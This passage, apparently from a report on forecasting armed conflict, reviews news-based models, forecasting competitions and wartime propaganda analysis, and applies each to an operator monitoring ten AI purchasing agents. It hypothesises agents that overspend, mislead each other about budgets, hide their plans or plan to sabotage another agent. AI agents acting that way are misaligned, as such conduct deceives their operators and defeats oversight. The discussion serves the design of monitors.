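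Much of the forecasting power came from topics that have nothing to do with fighting. When Mueller and Rauh removed the conflict topics, the AUROC without constants fell only from 0.82 to 0.79. The conflict topics alone did much worse. The most consistent predictor was a topic about courts and law enforcement, whose share of the news fell in the year before a conflict, even after they controlled for changes in all the other topics. They describe this as a correlation and do not claim that fewer trials cause wars. It still suggests that a monitor for the ten purchasing agents should track declines in routine talk about invoices and deliveries as well as increases in angry words.

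The records of battle deaths come partly from news reports, so the model may be using news to predict news. Mueller and Rauh therefore also forecast large refugee movements, which local staff count and report directly to the United Nations, and found that news topics predicted these too.

### The hard problem

Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, then asked what text adds to forecasts that already use a country's history of violence. They used more than four million articles and moved from yearly to monthly forecasts for about 190 countries. They defined an outbreak as a month with at least one death in armed conflict after a month with none, and counted 2,112.

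Almost 90 percent of conflict outbreaks come within two years of the previous conflict. In the month after a conflict stops, the chance of a new outbreak is close to 40 percent. After ten years of peace, the monthly chance is only around 0.2 percent. Mueller and Rauh call forecasting outbreaks in countries that have long been at peace the "hard problem".

They replaced the regression with a random forest, which averages the risk estimates of many decision trees. Theirs had 400 trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone died in fighting in the past six months and, if not, whether terrorism makes up more than 5 percent of the news. Its risk estimate is the share of past cases with the same answers that ended in an outbreak.

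One version of the model used only the text. Another used only the history of violence, measured as the number of months since the last death, since the last month with 50 deaths, and since the last month with 500. The table shows the AUROC of forecasts for each month from February 2005 to August 2020.

| Information used | All cases | No deaths for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.84 | 0.79 |
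| History of violence | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across all cases, adding news text to conflict history does not improve the forecasts. In the hard cases, history predicts no better than chance, and all the predictive power comes from the text. Text alone predicts better than history from about 30 months after the last conflict. *Using Past Violence and Current News to Predict Changes in Violence*, by the same two researchers, reports a similar result. Its model relied mostly on past violence, but text helped predict rare outbreaks in peaceful countries.

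A newly deployed group of agents with a clean record is a hard case in this sense, so the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to look for warnings in its messages. But an AUROC of 0.79 is of limited use when the base rate is 0.2 percent. If the scores for outbreak months and quiet months follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half the outbreaks also flags about 13 percent of the quiet months, and fewer than 1 warning in 100 is right.

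To show when such warnings are worth acting on, Mueller and Rauh assume that a conflict costs 100 billion dollars and that a month of preventive action costs 1 billion and works one time in four. Acting is then worth the money if the risk of conflict is above 4 percent, since 0.04 × 0.25 × 100 billion is 1 billion. If prevention works only one time in twenty, the risk must be above 20 percent. The best thresholds they found in their data were close to these, at 4.7 percent and nearly 20 percent. With the lower threshold, about 25 countries would have received help in an average month, and 16 percent of the interventions would have come before a real outbreak. The amounts are illustrative, but the same rule would work for an operator who knows the cost of a breakdown and the cost of checking a group of agents.

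In some cases, whether a warning counts as false depends on the scoring rules. The model gave a high risk for Lesotho in 2014, when soldiers fired shots in what observers described as a coup attempt. Nobody recorded a battle death, so the warning counts as false. In Tunisia and Cameroon, the risk stayed above the threshold for a long time before violence broke out. Under a one-month forecast window, most of those months count as false alarms, though the warnings might have been useful to someone trying to prevent the violence. In Belarus, the model gave no warning before the violence of August 2020.

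Hindsight may also have improved the results. Mueller and Rauh tuned their models on data from before 2005, but they compared several kinds of model in the test itself and found that the random forest did best. Other kinds also did well, so the effect is probably small. Hindsight cannot affect the results of live forecasting competitions, because entrants submit their forecasts before the events.

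### Language models that read the news

Topic shares omit most of what an article says about who did what to whom. In *From newswire to nexus*, Croicu and von der Maase (2025) tried to keep this information by forecasting for pairs of opponents, such as a government and a rebel group, instead of for countries. They chose the 25 pairs with the most news coverage and collected agency reports from 2015 to early 2023 that contained words such as "kill", "wound" or "massacre". They then used a small language model to identify which pair each article was about, which left 273,750 articles.

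For every pair and month, they combined excerpts about the fighting with excerpts about related matters, such as negotiations. They chose the excerpts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings. They then trained DeBERTa, a language model with 304 million parameters, to predict from the combined excerpts whether the fighting would escalate, ease, stay level or be absent.

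The researchers compared DeBERTa with a baseline forecast that drew at random from each pair's last 12 months in the training data. One month ahead, DeBERTa's average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) was almost twice the baseline's. Three months ahead, its advantage was smaller and less stable, and at six months its AUROC was no better than the baseline's. Mistral 7B, which is more than twenty times the size of DeBERTa, did worse than the baseline throughout, and the researchers could not explain why.

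The baseline may have been easier to beat than it looks, because it did not change during the 15-month test, while DeBERTa was given new articles every month. Croicu and von der Maase also defined escalation by the slope of a smoothed curve of deaths, which changes slowly, so a baseline that predicted next month would be like this month might have been harder to beat.

They report that the model's average precision one month ahead was 0.45 for de-escalation and 0.60 for escalation. These scores don't really show that de-escalation was harder to forecast, because a random guess has an average precision equal to the event's share of the cases, which was 33 percent for de-escalation and 51 percent for escalation. The model improved on a random guess by about 13 points for de-escalation and only 9 for escalation. They describe the model as weaker on de-escalation, and think the likely reason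 is that they searched for words about killing and so missed many reports of talks and agreements. That concern about the search words is still reasonable, and it applies to any monitor that collects only hostile messages.

Croicu and von der Maase trained their models for the task. Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, tested what general-purpose language models could forecast without such training. GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 predicted the next month's conflict trend in Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran between 2020 and 2024. Each model was tested once using only what it had learned in pretraining, and once with a summary of the past three months' news, measures of the news's tone and weekly counts of deaths.

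The researchers scored the answers by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the four possible trends and averages the four results, so rare trends count as much as common ones. The table gives GPT-4's scores.

| Country | From memory | With news and death counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Sudan | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Somalia | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Israel | 0.15 | 0.27 |
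| Iran | 0.16 | 0.20 |

From memory, GPT-4 was right in 75 percent of months in Sudan, but its accuracy, precision, recall and macro-F1 there are exactly what it would get by giving the most common answer every month. When it was given news, its accuracy fell slightly, to 73 percent, but it no longer gave the same answer every month, and its macro-F1 rose. The news text came with death counts, so it is impossible to tell how much of this improvement came from the text. LLaMA-2 improved less consistently.

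Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, found much the same habit in a larger test of 660 cases from 22 countries. Llama-3.3-70B predicted escalation in every case from the countries that English-language media covered least. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any case from the most heavily covered countries, so it missed all five escalations there. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into types instead of forecasting, which is the error Mueller and Rauh had tried to remove by dropping the country constants. A simple regression on eleven recent measurements that did not identify the country did better than both models.

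All of these language models are old as of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do. The test is still good, though. An operator who asks a language model to assess a group of agents could hide the group's name and purpose and check whether the forecast still follows events. Language models have not made topic models obsolete, either. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) still gives its models both LDA topic signals and conflict statistics to forecast escalation.

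### Reports by outsiders and messages by the parties

Every forecast in these studies uses text that other people wrote about the parties to a conflict. A reporter can describe a troop movement, a failed negotiation and a closed court in one article even if neither side has written about them, so news text is partly a record of actions. The operator of the purchasing agents already has a record of the agents' actions in the ledger. The agents' messages may therefore add less to that record than news adds to a count of battle deaths.

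Reporters also have less reason than the parties to hide what is about to happen, so misleading statements are a more serious problem with two agents competing for a budget than with a journalist describing them. Leaders' speeches are a closer human parallel to agents' messages, and good results with newspapers don't show that forecasts from speeches would also work.

Agent logs can be more complete than newspapers. Editors decide what to print, and Nemkova found that the most covered of the 22 conflict zones received 224 times as much English-language coverage as the least covered. An operator can store every message from every group, so a quiet week in the log means the agents wrote little.

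The nearest equivalent of a newspaper would be a separate model that reads the messages and the ledger and writes regular reports on the group. The news studies support forecasting from such reports more directly than forecasting from the agents' own words. With either source, the operator would need examples of breakdown to learn from, and ten agents that have never broken down provide none. Mueller and Rauh could predict outbreaks in peaceful countries because they had trained their model on outbreaks elsewhere.

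## Prospective records: how conflict warning systems fared on future events

A forecast made before the events happen cannot be adjusted to fit them. Governments and universities have worked on such forecasts of conflict since the 1990s, first using yearly country statistics and later using news reports, social media and monthly death counts.

### A model whose accuracy did not last

The Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded panel of academics, produced one of the best-known early models. *A global model for forecasting political instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) used data from 1955 to 2003 to distinguish countries heading for civil war or the loss of democracy from countries that stayed stable. The model did this two years ahead with over 80 percent accuracy, using only a few variables, the most important of which described political institutions. The countries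 most at risk were partial democracies with factionalism, where elections matter but politics has split into hostile camps.

If 2 percent of countries entered a crisis in a given year, and the model correctly classified 80 percent of those countries and 80 percent of the rest, only about 1 warning in 13 would be right.

The model's accuracy also fell. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) tested it on different periods. It did best in 1995–2004, the years Goldstone and colleagues had used to check it on data it had not been fitted to, and relatively poorly in the more recent period. The Arab uprisings of 2011, which broke out in autocracies rather than partial democracies, explain only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in a model of nonviolent uprisings and one of armed conflict, and they conclude that the causes of instability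 change over time.

Goldstone and colleagues had followed good practice by holding back some years of data for testing. But such a test only covers the conditions of those years. Conditions could change much faster for agent populations than for countries, since an operator may replace the underlying model several times a year. A monitor that worked on the old agents would need to be tested again on the new ones.

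### Daily news and announced protests

Later systems used daily news. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, began funding the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) in 2007. Its software read news stories and recorded each one as an event, such as one group threatening or attacking another. Statistical models used counts of these events to forecast rebellions, insurgencies, ethnic violence and other crises. Researchers have since used the event data in many other projects.

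EMBERS, funded by another US intelligence research agency, is closer to what an operator of AI agents would want. From November 2012 it forecast civil unrest in ten Latin American countries around the clock, using tweets, blogs, news and economic data. Each alert gave a date, a place, the kind of protest, the group likely to take part and a probability. MITRE, a non-profit organisation independent of the developers, scored the alerts against its own list of protests compiled from newspapers, measuring precision, recall, lead time and how many details were right.

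*"Beating the News" with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) reports that EMBERS did better than forecasts based on past rates of protest, and that it forecast both the rise and the fall of the June 2013 protests in Brazil. Its alerts came more than a week ahead on average, but the scoring measured lead time to the day newspapers reported a protest, not the day it took place. An alert could therefore count as early even if the protest had already begun.

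Protests are also easier to forecast than civil wars. They are common, so even an uninformative warning has a fair chance of being right, and organisers often announce them to attract a crowd. One of the EMBERS models looked for calls to protest that mentioned a future date. Agents recruiting others to a joint action might leave similar evidence on a shared board, but a single agent planning to overspend has no reason to announce it. *EMBERS at 4 Years* (Muthiah and colleagues, 2016), the team's own review of nearly four years of operation, discusses both missed and correct forecasts.

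### The first VIEWS competition

Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) run the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict. The VIEWS team has also organised two competitions in which other researchers had to forecast events that had not yet happened.

In the first, entrants had data up to August 2020 and forecast how the number of deaths in African countries would change between October 2020 and March 2021. They also made forecasts for 2017 to 2019, which gave the organisers more months to score. If *X* is the number of deaths in a month and *s* is how many months ahead the forecast looks, the quantity to predict was

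$$Y = \log(X_{t}+1) - \log(X_{t-s}+1)$$

It is zero when the number of deaths stays the same, positive when the number rises and negative when the number falls. The baseline always forecast no change.

Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) write in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that this baseline beat most of the models in the first competition on common measures. The result depends heavily on the measure, as Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*. The organisers used a new score called TADDA, which takes the distance between forecast and outcome and adds a penalty if the forecast had the wrong direction. No country-level entry beat the baseline on this score. But the baseline came last of the four forecasts that Bracher and colleagues compared on the older mean squared error, which squares each distance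 before averaging.

Suppose, for example, that deaths in a country have a 70 percent chance of staying level (*Y* = 0) and a 30 percent chance of almost tripling (*Y* = 1). A forecaster who knows these odds might report the average, 0.3. That forecast has an expected squared error of 0.21, better than the 0.30 for a forecast of no change. But under TADDA, which here is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, the informed forecast does worse, scoring 0.42 against 0.30. In the real data, 72 percent of the changes were exactly zero, and most entrants had designed their models to minimise squared error.

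Bracher and colleagues then built a simple forecast of their own, which treats a country's last nine monthly death counts as equally likely outcomes. They derived one version suited to squared error and another suited to TADDA. The table gives average scores for 2017 to 2019.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| Combination of all the competition entries | 0.559 | 0.385 |
| Last nine months, suited to squared error | 0.575 | 0.382 |
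| Last nine months, suited to TADDA | 0.662 | 0.363 |
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |

By squared error, the combined entries were 30 percent better than the "no change" baseline, so the models had some predictive skill. But a rule simple enough to apply in a spreadsheet came within 3 percent of them. The rule was slightly better for forecasts two to four months ahead, and the combined entries were better at five to seven months. "No change" was therefore too weak a baseline for squared error, though it was unfairly strong under the other score.

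The leading entries ranked similarly on the live forecasts, but the test lasted only six months. A sudden escalation in Tigray, a rise in deaths in Mali and a sharp fall in Mozambique dominated the country scores. On map squares about 55 kilometres across, two entries did beat the no-change baseline on TADDA.

### Forecasting a range of outcomes

A single predicted death count hides the risk that matters most to disaster planners. A forecast of exactly one death and a forecast of a 1 percent chance of 100 deaths have the same average, but only the second is a reason to prepare. Hegre and colleagues therefore asked for a full range of possible death counts, with their probabilities, in their second competition.

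Thirteen teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts in late June 2024. They had data up to April and had to forecast every month from July 2024 to June 2025, either for countries worldwide or for map squares in Africa and the Middle East. They also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023. The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\bigr)^2\,dx$$

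Here *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability of at most *x* deaths, and *y* is the actual number of deaths. The term in square brackets equals 1 when *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores zero, and probability placed far from *y* raises the score more than probability placed near it.

When violence is rare, a forecaster who knows the exact risk may score little better on this measure than one who always predicts zero deaths. Suppose that many places each have a 1 percent risk of 100 deaths in a month, and otherwise have none. A forecaster who gives exactly these odds scores 0.01 in a quiet month and 98.01 in a violent one, or 0.99 on average. A forecaster who always predicts zero deaths scores 0 and 100, or 1.00 on average. Knowing the exact risk improves the score by only 1 percent, or by 10 percent if the risk is 10 percent. To do much better, a forecaster has to tell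 the dangerous places from the safe ones. In the competition's data, 87 percent of country-months and 99 percent of the monthly records for map squares had no deaths.

Hegre and colleagues published scores for several simple benchmarks. The table shows their averages for countries over the six test years.

| Benchmark | CRPS |
|---|---|
| Any of the country's last 12 monthly counts, equally likely | 49.4 |
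| Random draws from all countries over the past 20 years | 56.2 |
| No deaths anywhere | 56.8 |
| Latest known monthly count continues | 158.2 |

The first of these, called Conflictology, was clearly the best. The last, which is closest to the "no change" rule of the first competition, did badly because of one year. Its score for 2023 was 679, far worse than the 54 for predicting no deaths anywhere, because it had carried the death counts of October 2022 through the whole of the following year. For the same reason, an operator choosing a baseline for a group of agents should use several recent weeks rather than only the last one, which may have been unusual.

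Conflictology was also hard to beat at forecasting events that had not yet happened. In February 2025, more than halfway through the live year, PRIO reported that Conflictology led the rankings for both countries and map squares. Two models followed closely in the country rankings. One, by Randahl and Vegelius, tracks which state of conflict a country is in, and the other is a Bayesian model by Brandt. The next-best model for map squares came from a team at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich.

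That team later reported in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) that its models ranked first among all contributions for map squares in the live year. Ranking ahead of the other teams is a weaker result than beating Conflictology, which the organisers supplied.

Mittermaier and colleagues' main model first estimates the chance of any deaths in a square, then the likely number if there are some. Over the six test years, its average CRPS was about 3 percent lower than that of predicting no deaths anywhere, and in 2018 it was 10 percent lower. They defend these small gains with a simulation, which indicated that small differences in the score reflect sizable differences in forecast quality. Their models also clearly beat the benchmarks in a comparison limited to countries and years with some violence. Both points are fair, because even perfect knowledge of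 a rare risk can improve the score only a little.

### Whether news text helped

One entry in each competition used the news topics described in the previous section. In the first competition, that entry, by Mueller and Rauh, was among the best at country-level forecasts for both past and future months. The organisers also tested how much worse the combined forecast became without each entry, and removing Mueller and Rauh's was among the most damaging. Their model therefore contributed something the others lacked. But it relied most on past violence, so the result does not show how much of that contribution came from text.

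In the second competition, the Conflict Forecast team combined past violence with 15 topics from a large collection of news. It was not among the leaders that PRIO named in February 2025. The winning entry for map squares used past violence, geography, population, climate and some economic data, but no news text.

We can't tell from these rankings whether text improves forecasts, because the entries also differed in many other ways. A proper test would run the same model with and without the news, as Mueller and Rauh did in their retrospective work. They found that text helps mainly in countries with no recent violence. These countries have few outbreaks, so even a large improvement there would barely change a competition score averaged over every country and month.

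### Records of violence and their errors

Forecasters need a record of past events to train their models and another to score them. Both usually come from news stories. Software that turns these stories into event records makes errors that a human reader would notice. It may record one protest several times because several papers covered it, or record a new riot after reading an article about the anniversary of an old one. *Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events* (Wang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2016) compared large databases of such records, including the ICEWS database, and found that they often disagreed about protests. Many of the records were duplicates or did not describe a protest.

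A model could adjust for a steady increase in duplicates, but a story that attracts attention gets more articles, so the error grows just when tension rises. Counting messages on a shared board has the same weakness, because ten agents may all repeat one complaint.

The VIEWS competitions used death counts from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, where people read reports and enter the events by hand. According to Mittermaier and colleagues, the place and number of deaths in such records are accurate enough for monthly forecasts. The harder problem is that some violence is never recorded, because reporters cannot get to some places and editors judge some killings more newsworthy than others. A forecast of violence in a remote district may therefore count as a false alarm only because nobody reported the deaths. Entering events carefully by hand also takes time, and Croicu and von der Maase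 note that even the earliest provisional data arrive at least a few weeks after the events.

The operator of the purchasing agents has a complete, up-to-date ledger and can therefore score a monitor more reliably than anyone can score these war-forecasting systems.

Rare events would remain a problem even if the records were perfect. Mittermaier and colleagues trained their models on data covering 13,110 map squares from 1990 onwards, and fewer than 0.4 percent of the monthly records contained any deaths. Most of the records with deaths came from places that were already violent, so a model can score well by forecasting that existing wars will continue.

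Reviewing the field, Croicu and von der Maase judge models based on past violence to be the best available for small areas by some margin, but say they cannot predict when a new conflict will begin or an old one end. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) tested a model called HydraNet that used only the times and places of past violence. On the main measure, HydraNet beat the 2020 version of VIEWS for all three types of violence, even though VIEWS also had political, economic and geographic data.

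For the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares around the border between Kenya and Somalia, according to *The geometry of conflict* (2026). Only 7 squares reached that level, so at most 37 percent of the predictions could have been right. The forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's violence. The paper promotes a rival model, which predicted 8 such squares, and one border region is little evidence about the whole system. But Mittermaier and colleagues found the same tendency in their own forecasts, which were better at identifying where people would die than when.

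The VIEWS forecast for 2026 also shows that a warning can come after the events it concerns have started. ReliefWeb (2025), a humanitarian news service, reported that the number of deaths projected for Sudan had more than doubled within a month as security there deteriorated. The revision was useful to aid agencies, but the escalation had already begun.

### How predictable is war?

In *Predicting armed conflict*, Cederman and Weidmann (2017) argue that researchers should lower their expectations. In their view, no amount of data and computing power will produce valid forecasts of political violence without a theory of how it arises. Data on many of its causes are poor, and governments sometimes misreport them. Conditions also change, so a pattern from past wars may not hold in the next one, as Bowlsby and colleagues found with the Task Force model. Other researchers go further and doubt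 that war is regular enough to forecast at all.

Forecasters accept much of this. In PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted*, the organisers of the first competition acknowledge that even sophisticated models miss sudden escalations and sudden falls in violence. They argue that the models still predict better than simple rules, and that combining different models gives better predictions than the average entry. Hegre and colleagues add that a forecast can be useful without giving the month of an outbreak. It can report a small risk of a very large war, and users can decide whether to prepare for it.

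Another reply, from Mittermaier and colleagues, is that some of what looks like chance may only reflect missing information. The outbreak of a war may seem random to someone who has no data on what the leaders intended. If so, better data could make wars more predictable.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Most people want a system that can name a peaceful country where war will begin soon, and the sceptics are right that no system described here has done that reliably. But the forecasters' models do rank places by risk better than guessing would, which has some value. For groups of agents, the reply about missing information is more interesting, because an operator can read the kind of messages that forecasters of wars never see, though those messages may not reveal what the agents will do.

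### When a warning changes nothing

A correct forecast can help prevent conflict only if someone acts on it, and there is very little evidence about whether anyone does. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of VIEWS's funders, lists the British, German and Canadian governments among the system's users. The VIEWS team rarely learns what users do with the forecasts, because the subject is politically sensitive. It counted more than 5,500 downloads from one data platform in 2025 but could not find out which decisions the forecasts had influenced.

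Rwanda in 1994 is a well-documented case of a warning that did not lead to action. On 11 January, Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeeping force there, cabled headquarters in New York. An informant who trained militia members had told the force about a hidden store of weapons. The informant had also received orders to register the Tutsi in the capital and believed the purpose was to kill them. Dallaire planned to seize the weapons within 36 hours.

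Headquarters refused permission, saying a raid went beyond the force's mandate, and told Dallaire to take the information to Rwanda's president. The genocide began twelve weeks later, on 7 April, and killed about 800,000 people. In 1999, an independent inquiry commissioned by the United Nations criticised officials for not giving the cable more attention and not following it up.

The warning was specific and left time to act, but Dallaire noted in his cable that the informant might be setting a trap. Officials had to weigh that possibility only months after peacekeepers had died in Somalia, and they had no agreed rule for how strong a warning had to be before the force could act. More accurate information might have helped them, but so would deciding in advance who could order a search and on what evidence.

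The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization is working with VIEWS on an arrangement of this kind. PRIO describes it as an attempt to build the forecasts into the decision procedure, so that a conflict index can trigger the release of money for preventing food crises. One model is parametric insurance, which pays out when a measurement passes an agreed level, without waiting for a damage assessment. An operator could set similar rules for agents, such as a spending freeze when the risk score passes a threshold. That would remove the delay while people argue about a warning, but each false alarm would stop the agents' work before anyone had checked the warning.

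## What the parties to a conflict say beforehand

During the Second World War, American and British analysts studied German propaganda to predict what Germany's leaders would do next. The propaganda came from one of the parties to the war, unlike newspaper reports.

### Inferences from Nazi propaganda

The American analysts at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could not take German broadcasts at face value, so they asked what purpose the wording served, and then what the German leaders must have expected or intended for that purpose to make sense. After the war, the political scientist Alexander George checked their inferences against German documents in *Propaganda Analysis* (1959).

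The CIA's review of Alexander L. George's *Propaganda Analysis* praises a British example of such reasoning. In 1943, German propaganda promised retaliation against Britain. British analysts assumed that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would not mislead the German public about a new source of strength, and concluded that a new weapon existed. They also assumed that he would not promise it more than about three months ahead, so they could estimate when German leaders expected to use it. The first flying bombs did not hit London until June 1944. Analysts can correctly infer when leaders expect something to happen and still get the date wrong, because the leaders may be mistaken.

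The FCC's analysts did worse before the Allied landings in North Africa in 1942. Nobody had told them to look for signs that Germany was worried about North Africa, so they kept looking for German reactions to a possible landing in northern Europe. A monitor that checks only for disputes about money could similarly miss a quarrel over access to files.

George's accuracy rate covers only the inferences he could score, and he chose his 20 case studies to illustrate the range of problems the analysts faced. Neither gives a recall figure, because an attack the analysts never thought about produces no inference to score. George recognised that leaders may skip the propaganda that would normally prepare the public for an attack. He cautiously concluded that propaganda analysis can be an objective tool for some kinds of inference, and that analysts can improve it.

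### How a text handles opposing views

Psychologists later developed measures that need less knowledge of the author's plans. One is integrative complexity, the degree to which a text recognises several legitimate viewpoints or considerations and connects them. *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) describes how trained readers score it from 1 to 7. A text scores 1 if it allows only one view, 3 if it accepts at least two without linking them, 5 if it links them, for example through a trade-off, and 7 if a general principle explains how the links work. Even numbers are for texts in between.

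One of the ten purchasing agents might write, "Agent 4 took more than its share and must pay it back." This scores 1. Another might write, "Agent 4 overspent, but its parts were urgent, so let it borrow from next week's share and keep the limit." This would score about 5, because the agent accepts both the limit and the urgent need and finds a way to satisfy both. In practice, scorers rate whole paragraphs and average the scores of at least five paragraphs for each person and period.

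The score depends on how the writer argues, not on what the writer recommends. A careful plan to sabotage Agent 4 could score higher (5) than a plea for peace on any terms (1).

*Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises* (Suedfeld and Tetlock, 1977) scored the complexity of diplomatic messages from five crises. The crises of 1914 and 1950 led to the First World War and the Korean War, while the Agadir crisis of 1911, the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended without war. Leaders' messages were significantly less complex in the crises that ended in war. As the climax approached, complexity fell in 1914 and rose in 1962.

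Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez (1977), in *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity*, scored the complexity of United Nations speeches about the Middle East from 20 of the years between 1947 and 1976. Complexity generally fell in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973, and it fell most in Israel's speeches.

Israeli and Arab speeches were also simple in 1976, and the paper suggests that either the civil war in Lebanon was escalating or a major new outbreak of hostilities was near. Egypt's president flew to Jerusalem in November 1977, Israel invaded southern Lebanon in March 1978, and Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979. Whether the forecast was right depends on which event counts and how soon it had to happen, and the researchers had specified neither.

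One explanation for the fall in complexity before a war is that prolonged stress wears leaders out until they settle for a simple solution, such as attacking. Another is that leaders simplify their statements on purpose to look firm. If the first explanation is correct, the pattern may not carry over to AI agents, since nobody knows whether language models have anything like this exhaustion.

The evidence on surprise attacks is more encouraging for anyone worried about deception. In *Changes in Integrative Complexity Prior to Surprise Attacks*, Suedfeld and Bluck (1988) found that the attacker's statements became simpler before the attack, while the victim's did not. This change occurred even though a government planning a surprise attack has good reason to keep sounding open to compromise, and the cheap-talk model implies that an observer can learn little from what such a government says.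 An operator could look for the same change by comparing each agent's messages with its earlier ones.

### Power and affiliation

The psychologist David Winter studied what leaders write about. He expects war to be more likely when they use a lot of power imagery and little affiliation imagery. Power imagery is about controlling, influencing or impressing others, as in "We will make Agent 4 repay". Affiliation imagery is about friendly relations, as in "we want to go on working with Agent 4".

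*War Motives*, a set of figures from this research, reports the difference between the two for government messages in 1914 and 1962. The difference rose from −8.3 early in the crisis to 3.3 late in it for Britain and Germany combined, and fell from 10.7 to −10.5 for the United States and the Soviet Union. These trends match how each crisis ended, but the early scores alone would have made the Cuban crisis look more likely than the 1914 crisis to end in war.

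Winter also paired nine crises that ended in war or armed intervention with similar ones that ended more peacefully. In the table, a positive difference means that power imagery exceeded affiliation imagery by more in the first crisis of each pair, as Winter expected.

| Violent crisis | Peaceful crisis | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican War | Oregon boundary | 0.92 | 0.025 |
| American Civil War | Compromise of 1850 | 0.05 | not significant |
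| First World War | Crises of 1909–1912 | 0.97 | 0.018 |
| Poland, 1939 | Munich, 1938 | 0.46 | 0.016 |
| US and Japan, 1941 | US and Japan, 1939 | −1.16 | 0.067 |
| US in Vietnam | US in Indochina | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Soviet Union in Hungary | Soviet Union in Poland | 2.21 | below 0.001 |
| Bay of Pigs | Cuban missile crisis | 0.62 | not significant |
| Iraq and Kuwait, 1990 | Iraq and Kuwait, 1961 | 0.05 | not significant |

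Eight of the nine differences are in the expected direction, and four are significant at the 5 percent level. The one in the wrong direction is from the crisis before the attack on Pearl Harbor, when Japan was hiding its plans, though one case cannot show that secrecy was the reason. The result for integrative complexity on the same nine pairs was weaker. It was higher in the peaceful crises, as expected, but the difference was not significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.075).

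The meta-analysis *Implicit motives and conflict intensity* (2026) combines 24 studies that compared documents from more and less intense conflicts. Documents from the more intense conflicts had more power imagery, by 0.55 standard deviations, and less affiliation imagery, by 0.19, though the affiliation difference was not statistically significant. The power difference corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.65, so at a base rate of 1 percent nearly all warnings would be false.

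Power imagery may also help cause escalation. In an experiment reported in *The Motivational Basis of Concessions and Compromise*, Langner and Winter asked participants to reply to a diplomatic letter. The motive imagery and concessions in the letter affected their replies, and the imagery in those replies was related to the policies they chose.

Misreporting can add to this effect. Winter (2003), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, compared British and German statements from 1914 with reports of them in newspapers and diplomatic documents. Each side's reports exaggerated the power imagery in the other side's statements and played it down in its own. The pattern was different in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. An operator could check automatically for this kind of distortion between agents, because the log contains both an agent's original message and other agents' summaries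 of it.

### Few crises, known endings

These studies cover very few conflicts. If two of five crises end in war, a worthless measure has a one in ten chance of giving those two the lowest scores. Winter's tests count each document as a separate case, even though documents from the same crisis have much in common. If each of the nine pairs counts once instead, a worthless measure would get at least eight right about 2 percent of the time. That is reasonable evidence of a real difference, but much weaker than the p-value below 0.001 that Winter reports for the nine together.

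The choice of cases matters more for forecasting. Researchers picked most of these crises knowing how they had ended, so wars make up around half the sample. Critics objected that some of Winter's peaceful crises were early stages of conflicts that later led to war. In a letter to *Inference*, Winter replied that similar pairs make it easier to isolate what differed, and that the Compromise of 1850 did delay the Civil War. This is a good defence of using the pairs to explain war, but a forecaster also needs the false-alarm rate in ordinary months, which pairs of well-known crises cannot provide. The United Nations study comes closer because it included speeches from peaceful years.

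Complexity can also fall for many other reasons. In a review of earlier research, Suedfeld and colleagues report that it fell among American presidential candidates during election campaigns, students as an exam approached and people exposed to noise. Politicians who attack a policy tend to argue more simply than those who defend it. American and Soviet leaders' statements became simpler before two crises over Berlin that did not lead to war. A deadline or a change of instructions might also make purchasing agents' messages simpler.

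Scorers who recognise a crisis might also let its outcome influence their scores. *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology* (Suedfeld, 2010) describes the usual precautions. Researchers remove names and dates as far as possible and shuffle the paragraphs, and a second person rescores 10 to 20 percent of them. A paragraph about missiles in Cuba would still be recognisable. However, tests with informed and uninformed scorers found no major differences, so this is probably a smaller problem than the choice of cases.

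Independent replication came slowly. *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010), Suedfeld's review of three decades of research, notes that he or his students carried out most of the early studies.

Suedfeld also reports a newer test, on the 2008 war between Georgia and Russia. Scorers rated the complexity of all 1,255 paragraphs of speeches and interviews that Georgia's president gave from April to September. Complexity fell after Russia shot down a Georgian drone in April, rose during negotiations from 19 May to 6 August, and fell steeply in the period that began on 7 August. Suedfeld treats this as support for the measure's predictive power. But the last period includes the war itself, and complexity was relatively high in the eleven weeks before it, so anyone monitoring the scores would have seen less cause for concern just before the fighting began.

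### Scoring by computer

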